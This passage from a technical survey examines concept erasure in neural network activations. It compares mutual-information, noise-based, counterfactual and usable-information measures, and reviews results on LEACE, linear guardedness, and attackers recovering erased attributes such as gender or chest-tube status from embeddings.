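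For continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite, because the exact value of a continuous activation has infinitely many digits and the input determines all of them. Amjad and Geiger proved this for almost all weights and for several common activation functions. In concept erasure, the mutual information between the layer and a discrete label is finite, because the label has finite entropy, as Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) point out in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*. It still barely changes under erasure because the network can store information in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, which is also why the mutual information with the input is infinite.

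Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw their estimate of mutual information rise and then fall because they sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins before calculating it. Binning merges activations that lie close together, so the estimate fell as training pulled activations into clusters. With much finer bins, of width 0.0001, the estimate stayed at about 12 bits in all hidden layers for almost all of training.

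Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and others proposed adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron, during both training and measurement. The information then depends on the weights, because it falls when two activations move so close together that the noise makes them hard to tell apart. A tanh network with a noise standard deviation of around 0.01 performed about as well as the deterministic version and learned similar representations. In these noisy networks, the information fell during training as the activations for inputs with the same label formed clusters.

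Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, avoid binning and noise by defining a new quantity, conserved differential information. For a continuous input U and a layer f, it is the differential entropy of f(U) minus the average logarithm of f's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much f stretches or shrinks volumes. It is largest when f is invertible, so it roughly measures how far a layer is from being invertible. But they still use ordinary mutual information to measure information about the label, so their quantity does not help with erasure.

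### Adding noise to erased activations

The noisy counterpart for erasure is I(PX + N; Z), where N is Gaussian noise independent of the text and its label. Two of the earlier four-point examples show its effect. In one, the erased plural verbs lie at 2 and −2 and the singular verbs at 1 and −1. In the other, small shifts stop the points from merging exactly, leaving the plural verbs at 1.00025 and −1.00075 and the singular verbs at 1.00075 and −1.00125. Without noise, both examples keep one bit of information about grammatical number.

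| Standard deviation of the noise | Bits left, points far apart | Bits left, points nearly merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.00045 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.0000045 |

Before the erasure, the mutual information in both examples is almost exactly one bit at all these noise levels. The last column follows from an approximation. If two equally likely points are a small distance Δ apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, a noisy observation gives approximately Δ²/(8σ² ln 2) bits of information about which point it came from. Here Δ is 0.0005.

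Adding noise therefore distinguishes two cases that a linear probe and noiseless mutual information cannot tell apart. The probe detects the concept in neither case, and noiseless mutual information is at its maximum in both. The observer can still apply any classifier to the noisy activation, with no limit on computation, but no classifier can recover a difference that the noise has obscured.

If someone actually adds the noise before passing the activation on, the data processing inequality guarantees that nothing computed from the noisy activation alone can have more than 0.0000045 bits of information about number in the second example. But if the noise exists only in the measurement, the guarantee does not cover the network, which still receives PX. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy criticise the earlier information-bottleneck experiments for this reason. They call it ill-advised to measure a deterministic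 network by binning or adding noise, because the result depends on a bin size or noise level that the researcher chose and that is not part of the network.

Adilova and colleagues object that people rarely use networks with added Gaussian noise, so they study dropout, a common training method that multiplies neuron outputs by random numbers. Binary dropout, which sets random neurons to zero, leaves the information between a continuous input and a layer infinite, except when it cuts off the input completely. Dropout with continuous noise makes this information finite under mild conditions. But networks normally run without dropout after training, so this noise is usually absent when someone erases a concept from a trained model.

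### What finite precision changes

Deployed networks have a built-in limit on detail because computers round numbers. In the example with nearly merged points, the information that remains depends on the number format used to store the four surviving values. The standard 32-bit format keeps all four distinct, so one bit remains. The standard 16-bit format has a spacing of about 0.001 just above 1. It separates the two positive values but rounds both negative ones to the same number, which leaves half a bit. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in machine learning, rounds both positive values to 1 and both negative values to −1, which leaves no information.

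The counting argument assumed exact real numbers, but a computer can store only finitely many vectors. Since there are infinitely many possible texts, some must share a vector. Real models can be far from this limit. The 768 coordinates of a BERT activation take up 12,288 bits in a 16-bit format, while specifying a text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, from a vocabulary of about 30,000 takes only about 7,600 bits. There are therefore vastly more storable vectors than texts, and rounding does not force any two of these texts to share one. Adilova and colleagues similarly note that binning at computer precision gives a mutual information equal to the logarithm of the dataset's size, the maximum, unless the network itself maps different inputs to the same point.

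Rounding can also preserve information that exact projection would remove. A computer rounds at each step of calculating PX, not just at the end, which can leave a tiny remnant of the removed component in the result. Two activations that would merge in exact arithmetic may then stay distinct, and the stored vector may have more information about the label than PX has in theory, though never more than X has.

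### The choice of noise

One objection to the noisy measure is that it depends on the units of the activations. Suppose we multiply every activation in the second example by 1,000 and divide the next layer's weights by 1,000. The network behaves exactly as before, but noise of 0.1 now leaves 0.98 bits instead of 0.0000045. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list invariance under invertible maps among the desirable properties of mutual information, and adding noise of a fixed size removes this invariance.

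LEACE and mean projection leave the same information when there is no noise, but with equal noise in every direction, LEACE leaves at least as much as mean projection and sometimes more. It leaves at least as much because an orthogonal projection of the noisy LEACE output recovers everything useful in the noisy mean-projection output. It can leave more because mean projection puts the points closer together, so the noise blurs them more.

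The reply is that full invariance caused the problem, because a measure that no invertible map can change cannot detect an erasure that is invertible on the activations that occur. Usable information also gives up some invariance and requires choosing a predictive family.

The dependence on units disappears if the noise has the same covariance as the unedited activations, multiplied by a small constant. Any invertible linear change of coordinates then transforms the noise along with the activations, so the result for LEACE stays the same. Researchers still have to choose the constant. They could match it to noise that the system really has, or report the information over a range of noise levels, as in the table above.

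In a real network, the noise may need to be large to hide anything. Nikolaou and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations for 100,000 prompts and found that the closest pair was 0.620 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, an observer who knew both activations would confuse them only about once in a thousand times. An observer who can still identify the text can also work out its label. Erasing one direction brings two activations closer together, but usually only slightly unless they differ mainly along that direction.

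The noisy information is also difficult to estimate from a sample. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report an estimator that exploits the known noise, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. Goldfeld, Polyanskiy and others proved that every good estimator needs exponentially many samples in the general case they consider, so the estimator's guarantee is of little use for layers with hundreds of neurons. A probe trained on noisy activations still gives a lower bound on the noisy information.

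### Correlated features and the counterfactual distribution

Noise hides small differences, but the remaining coordinates may also differ greatly between the classes because some other feature happens to correlate with the label. In Guerner and colleagues' toy example with "goes" and "walk", removing the number axis leaves 0.88 bits of information about number, because the lemma indicates the number. The two lemmas can be arbitrarily far apart, so moderate noise would have no effect.

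Guerner and colleagues consider this the correct erasure because it removes exactly the axis that encodes number. Only a projection that also removed the lemma, and so sent everything to zero, could reduce I(PX;Z) to zero. They conclude that the usual mutual information is the wrong test of whether an erasure has found the right subspace.

Their alternative breaks the link between the two components. Let P be an orthogonal projection, so that PX is the remaining component and (I − P)X is the removed one. Guerner and colleagues define a counterfactual distribution q in which each component keeps its own distribution p but the two are independent:

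q(PX, (I − P)X) = p(PX) · p((I − P)X).

In effect, they take the remaining component from one text and the removed component from another, add them, and let the model predict the next word from the sum. The label Z is the grammatical number of that word.

In the toy example, the lemma is "go" with probability 0.7, and the number is singular with probability 0.7. Under q these are independent, so "goes" has probability 0.49, "go" and "walks" each have 0.21, and "walk" has 0.09. The lemma now gives no information about number, so the counterfactual mutual information I_q(Z;PX) is zero, and the number axis has all 0.88 bits of information about number.

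Two definitions follow. P is an ε-eraser if

I_q(Z;PX) < ε,

so that the remaining component has almost no counterfactual information about the label. I − P is an ε-encapsulator if

I_q(Z;X) − I_q(Z;(I − P)X) < ε,

so that the removed component alone has nearly all of it. Erasure does not imply encapsulation. Suppose the model predicts a plural verb whenever the two components have the same sign, and each sign is equally likely. Neither component alone says anything about number, so P is a perfect eraser, but together they determine it completely.

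Guerner and colleagues add two conditions on the information an activation carries about the next word once the label is known. Containment requires the removed component to contain little of this information, and stability requires the remaining component to preserve it.

Because the label comes from the model's own prediction, I_q(Z;PX) measures how much that prediction still depends on the remaining component when the removed one is random. In the example with erased points at ±2 and ±1, I_q(Z;PX) is zero if the model predicts the number from the sign of the first coordinate, which the erasure removes, and one bit if it predicts the number from the size of the second coordinate. The activations and the ordinary mutual information are the same in both cases.

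### Results for LEACE

Guerner and colleagues applied this measure to LEACE, using verb number in English and grammatical gender in French. They fitted P on natural text, sampled activations while the models generated text, and considered only words from lists of singular and plural verbs or masculine and feminine adjectives. They divided each quantity by I(Z;X), the information in the original activations. The erasure ratio is 1 − I_q(Z;PX)/I(Z;X), and the encapsulation ratio is I_q(Z;(I − P)X)/I(Z;X). Both ratios would be 1 in a perfect result. The ordinary ratio is the erasure ratio with I(Z;PX) in place of I_q(Z;PX).

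| Label and model | Erasure | Ordinary ratio | Encapsulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

For number, one direction alone has about half of the original information, and removing it leaves a little under a quarter. The other quarter or so appears in neither component alone. The model may need both components together to use it, or it may disappear because the distribution changed. Removing the direction did little other damage, with stability ratios of 1.00 for GPT-2 large and 1.05 for Llama 2. The results for gender were worse, which Guerner and colleagues attribute to the French model being smaller and trained on less data.

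They also tested opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. Each review ended with a prompt such as "The food was", so that the model's next word would express an opinion. Over all labels and models, including number and gender, the average was 0.64 for erasure and 0.50 for encapsulation. For the restaurant labels, the ordinary ratio was usually far below the counterfactual one. Guerner and colleagues take this as a sign that LEACE had found the right direction more accurately than an ordinary analysis would suggest, and that correlated features held much of the remaining information. They could not tell whether information was left under q because correlated features had distorted the direction LEACE found or because the encoding was nonlinear.

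The counting argument implies that the ordinary ratios in the table should be zero if P merges no activations. Their actual values, 0.69 and 0.75, suggest that the experiment measured something narrower than Shannon information, probably what the model's output layer can predict from the projected activation. If so, comparing them with the counterfactual ratio shows how recombination changes the model's predictions, but not how much Shannon information correlated features preserve.

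The figures also seem to depend on how they are measured. In an earlier draft, Guerner and colleagues reported that LEACE erased only about half of the number information in GPT-2 large and about 30% of the gender information in the French model. One difference is that the draft left out words the model splits into several tokens, while the later version includes them.

Guerner and colleagues also tested whether the removed direction controls the model's output. They replaced an activation's removed component with components from texts of a chosen grammatical number, then checked whether the model preferred the matching verb form. Both English models did so almost as often as the unedited models chose the correct form. In French, the replacement worked less well than erasure alone. So the direction that LEACE finds for number can steer the model even though it contains only about half of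 the information about number.

### Activations that actually occur

The counterfactual measure does not measure how much someone can learn from a real edited activation. In the toy example, I_q(Z;PX) is zero, but anyone who sees the lemma in a real activation still gains the full 0.88 bits. Likewise, a reader of an edited biography might guess the subject's gender from their profession, but a measure that makes gender and profession independent would exclude that information. These correlations are often the main concern for privacy or fairness, so they should be included, as they are in ordinary mutual information.

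Another difficulty is that most of the recombined activations correspond to no text. They are unlike anything the model processed in training, so its predictions on them may reveal little about how it normally works. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that the two components are probably never independent in practice. They chose the distribution so that the correct subspace would score best, which makes it suitable for finding the direction a model uses for a concept. Optimising this score directly would require nested sums over all possible activations, so they used LEACE to find the direction instead.

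## Can a later layer or an attacker use what remains?

The three responses differ most over what happens after the edit. The network keeps computing after the edited layer, and linear probes may predict the concept better from later activations than from the edited ones.

One small layer can make an erased label available to a linear probe again. In the earlier four-point example, erasure leaves the plural verbs at 2 and −2 on the remaining coordinate y and the singular verbs at 1 and −1, so a linear probe gains nothing from y. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units, computing max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0), turn the plural verbs into (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the singular verbs into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two outputs sum to 2 for plural verbs and 1 for singular ones, so a linear probe on this layer recovers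 the whole bit. Linear usable information can therefore rise from zero at one layer to the label's full entropy at the next.

### When protection carries over

Let Y be the edited activation and g the computation that follows it. An observer sees g(Y) and may use any classifier u in a family U. Suppose that V, the family the erasure protects against, contains every combination u(g(·)). Then V can copy each of the observer's predictions directly from Y, so H_V(Z|Y) cannot exceed H_U(Z|g(Y)). If both families can also output the true label frequencies as a constant prediction, subtracting from H(Z) gives

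I_U(g(Y)→Z) ≤ I_V(Y→Z).

This is the data processing inequality with an added condition. The condition always holds when V contains all functions. When V and U both contain only linear classifiers, it holds if g is also linear, but it fails with the two ReLUs. The family used to judge an erasure therefore has to include everything the observer can compute from the edited activation.

### Linear classifiers with two classes

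People often erase a concept from a network's last layer and then fit a linear classifier for some other task, such as predicting a profession, hoping that its predictions will not depend on the erased concept. *LEACE* lists statistical parity of every linear classifier among the conditions equivalent to equal class means. This parity applies to the classifier's scores, which have the same average for every label, but its decisions can still differ between labels. On the four erased points, a classifier that outputs "yes" when y is above 1.5 does so for half of the plural verbs and none of the singular ones. Its decisions therefore give about 0.31 bits of information about number.

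Ravfogel and colleagues prove that two-class decisions leak nothing under a stricter condition. They use a family V_δ whose members compute the probability that logistic regression would assign, then output only δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of one half it falls. Let Ŷ be the decision of any two-class linear classifier on the edited activations h(X), and let the concept also have two values. Their theorem states that

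if I_Vδ(h(X)→Z) < ε, then I_Vδ(Ŷ→Z) < ε.

The proof shows that V_δ meets the condition for protection to carry over. Ŷ divides the space along one flat boundary, and someone who sees only Ŷ can keep that division, reverse it or ignore it. After rounding, V_δ contains all three options. Ordinary logistic regression does not meet the condition, because using the answers in the example requires a probability of 1 on one side of the boundary and 1/3 everywhere on the other, which logistic regression cannot produce.

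Rounding turns the condition into one about accuracy. For δ above one half, the definition gives

I_Vδ(X→Z) = (A − A₀) log₂(δ / (1 − δ)),

where A is the accuracy of the best linear classifier and A₀ is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. LEACE does not guarantee that A equals A₀. On the four erased points A is 3/4 and A₀ is 1/2, so with δ = 0.9 the rounded family still has 0.79 bits of usable information, and the theorem offers little protection.

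If no linear classifier can predict a balanced label even slightly better than chance, the representation is independent of the label. Every half-space then has the same probability for both labels, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions that agree on every half-space are identical.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove an approximate version for balanced labels. Suppose the best linear classifier beats chance by less than ε. Then the differences between the two labels in how often a two-class classifier answers "yes" and "no" add up to at most 4ε. The four points reach this bound, since the best linear classifier beats chance by 0.25 and the rates of "yes" and "no" each differ by one half, for a total of 1.

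### Four quadrants

Ravfogel and colleagues show that the same protection does not hold for classifiers with many classes, including the output layer of a language model, although earlier work assumed it would. Their example uses points in the four quadrants of a plane. In a simple version, the plural verbs lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the singular verbs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so linear guardedness holds.

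We can now add a classifier with one class per quadrant and weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). For the point (1, 1), its scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The scores are no use to a linear probe, because each one averages zero for both labels. But the classifier then applies softmax, which makes each class's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With α = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

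| Point | Label | Quadrant 1 | Quadrant 2 | Quadrant 3 | Quadrant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | plural | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| (−1, −1) | plural | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| (−1, 1) | singular | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| (1, −1) | singular | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.776 |

Quadrants 1 and 3 have a combined probability of 0.79 for plural verbs and 0.21 for singular ones. A second linear classifier can add the probabilities of these two quadrants and recover the label every time. It can also recover the label from the predicted quadrant alone.

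The general theorem covers any data in which flat boundaries divide the space into K regions with only one label in each. If the label is balanced, there is a K-class linear classifier whose predictions contain as close to one bit of usable information as desired. The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training on an ordinary task would produce it.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on BERT activations of biographies, reduced to 256 dimensions. They erased gender with RLACE, an earlier method that trains a projection against a linear probe. After erasure, linear probes predicted gender less than two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. They also trained classifiers to distinguish between the professions in each of 15 pairs, such as physician and nurse. These classifiers' decisions leaked far less about gender than a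 linear probe could extract from the unedited activations. Two-class classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender leaked more, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to RLACE's imperfect protection on new data.

They then trained softmax classifiers with 2 to 64 classes, each together with a linear classifier that predicted gender from its output. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. Each pair is in effect a small neural network trained to predict gender, so the result shows what an attacker can do. How much an ordinary classifier for many professions leaks remains unknown from this experiment, because all the multiclass classifiers reported were trained to reveal gender. *LEACE* acknowledges this kind of leak in a footnote and notes that stacking two classifiers is no longer a linear setup.

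### Attackers from a different family

A nonlinear family does not solve the problem if the attacker uses a different one. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with fair representation learning, which trains features to reveal as little as possible about a sensitive attribute. They used three datasets: Adult, where the attribute was gender; German credit, where it was age; and Heritage Health, where it was a combination of age and gender with 18 possible values.

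They trained features against three families of attackers, then attacked each set of features with all three. Two families were neural networks, with two and three layers, and the third predicted the attribute by a distance-weighted vote among the training examples. Each attacker usually extracted the least from features trained against its own family. In one case, features trained against the weighted vote looked evenly mixed in a plot, but a two-layer network predicted the attribute from them with an AUROC of 0.857.

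Xu and colleagues prove that adding classifiers to a family can never raise its conditional entropy. A guarantee against one family therefore also covers any smaller family inside it, as long as both can output the label frequencies. This result does not apply to the weighted vote and the two-layer network, because neither family contains the other.

### Leakage within a task class

An attacker may also know something besides the edited activation. Belrose and colleagues found a sign of this problem in a profession classifier that used BERT activations. Within each profession, they compared how often it predicted the profession correctly for women and for men. Erasing gender lowered the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This can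 happen under linear guardedness because it makes the class means equal over the whole population but not within each profession.

He and colleagues studied this kind of leakage for hospitals that share image embeddings. A hospital might release embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but the embeddings might also show whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. The made-up example below shows what can happen when an erasure keeps one useful coordinate.

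| Patients | Share of all patients | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40% | 0.25 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10% | 1 |
| No collapse, tube | 10% | −1 |
| No collapse, no tube | 40% | −0.25 |

The average value is zero both with and without a tube, so linear guardedness holds. But within each diagnosis, the value is 0.75 lower for patients with a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can subtract 1.25 from the value for patients with a collapsed lung. This gives −1 for every patient with a tube and −0.25 for every patient without one, so a linear classifier that uses both the value and the diagnosis makes no mistakes.

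He and colleagues show that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Let T be the task label, here the diagnosis, and q the share of patients with T = 1. Within group t, let μ_t be the mean edited activation, ρ_t the share of patients with a tube, and c_t the covariance between the edited activation and the tube label. Linear guardedness makes the overall covariance zero, so by the law of total covariance

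0 = (1−q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1−q)(ρ₁−ρ₀)(μ₁−μ₀).

If tubes are more common in one group and the groups still have different means, the last term is not zero. Then at least one of c₀ and c₁ must be nonzero, so a linear probe within that group can predict the tube. The only way to avoid this is to make μ₀ and μ₁ equal, which also removes the linear signal about the diagnosis.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. After erasure, the embeddings still revealed more about chest tubes than the diagnosis did by itself. An attacker who also knew the diagnosis could tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Embeddings from two other networks gave 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE. A hospital might miss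 this leak if it tested the edited embeddings only by themselves, because their AUROC of 0.804, reported earlier, is lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

Most of this leakage was nonlinear. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606 within diagnosis groups on RAD-DINO embeddings. In a separate analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released embeddings themselves, so its guarantee held exactly for those embeddings, but logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups. The evidence from X-rays is limited to one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

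There was more leakage in the celebrity photographs, where the average AUROC within task classes after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the vision model. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the attacker's original advantage over chance.

He and colleagues propose removing c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance. For two-valued labels, this removes at most two directions. On the X-rays, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, while their method lowered it only to 0.865. Leakage within diagnosis groups was almost the same, at 0.767. They deliberately give up linear guardedness over the whole population, and their method, like LEACE, does not stop nonlinear attackers. On the celebrity photographs, its benefit was mostly limited to strongly related attributes, and the average improvement did not pass their preset statistical test.

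Even full independence guarantees protection only against observers who see nothing but the edited activation. Suppose the task label and the concept are independent fair coin tosses, and the edited activation records only whether they match. The activation is independent of the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work the concept out. When the task label and the concept are related, as He and colleagues prove, any activation that is independent of the concept but informative about the task must give someone who knows the task label information about the concept.

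### What a change in behaviour shows

Linear erasure can still have large effects on a network. The losses reported earlier for LLaMA 7B come from a procedure that Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at the input of every transformer block. The procedure fits LEACE one block at a time, in order, because each edit changes the activations that later blocks receive. They fitted it on about four million tokens with automatically assigned part-of-speech tags and evaluated it on another four million. The table gives the loss in bits per byte for all seven models they tested and for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

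| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

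Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The control with random directions partly supports their claim, because it rules out the number of removed directions alone as the cause.

The rise in loss does not show that part-of-speech information is gone. The later layers may depend on the directions that LEACE removes, so the loss could rise even if the information is still present in a form those layers never learned to use.

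The rise also does not show that LEACE removed only part of speech. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. That predictor uses no information about earlier words, including their parts of speech. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information and could adjust to its absence would do at least as well. The additional loss must therefore come from other damage, probably because the edits gave later layers inputs unlike any in their training. The LLaMA models may have similar damage without doing worse than the frequency predictor.

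The random control does not measure this damage, because the directions that separate parts of speech may also carry other features, and removing them may change the activations far more than removing random ones. The result also depends on the erasure method. Spectral attribute removal pushed all seven models above the frequency baseline, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that using it alone would have overstated the importance of part of speech. They recommend further tests with narrower concepts and more specific measures of behaviour.

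A small change in behaviour is also hard to interpret. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at a single layer of BERT, the effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. With iterative nullspace projection, the effect was largest at layer 6. An edit to an early layer may have little effect either because the network does not use the concept there or because later layers reconstruct it from what remains.

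### Matching the family to the observer

If a later layer is a fixed linear head and only its scores matter, linear classifiers are the right family to guard against. LEACE then makes the head's average scores equal across concept classes on the data used to fit it. If people act on the head's decisions, the family must also include classifiers that use those decisions. When the head chooses among several classes, these are classifiers that can tell which of its decision regions an activation falls in.

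Researchers know the weights of a network's remaining layers, so they can run the edited activations through them and train probes on each later layer to test whether the label becomes linearly available again. Concept scrubbing would remove this linear information again at the next block, but units inside a block can still use it between two edits, as the two ReLUs do. Belrose and colleagues suggest applying scrubbing during training as well. The network would then be more like an attacker than a fixed observer, because its weights could adapt to the edits. Belrose and colleagues do not know whether it would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly to get around the scrubbing.

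An attacker who trains on edited activations is the hardest case because nobody knows in advance which classifiers, how much data or what other information the attacker will have. Ravfogel and colleagues advise designing an erasure to stop a specific adversary. For their part, He and colleagues recommend testing nonlinear attackers within each task class, and using access restrictions or data use agreements where erasure is not enough.

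Defenders of usable information accept that someone has to choose the family of classifiers, and they prefer a guarantee against a named family to an unspecified one. Defenders of independence avoid this choice in theory, but they test their erasers with trained probes, so in practice they also choose a family. Adding noise replaces the choice of classifiers with a choice of noise level, and other information can still help an attacker. The counterfactual measure of Guerner and colleagues uses the model itself as the observer, so it suits questions about the remaining layers better than questions about an attacker.
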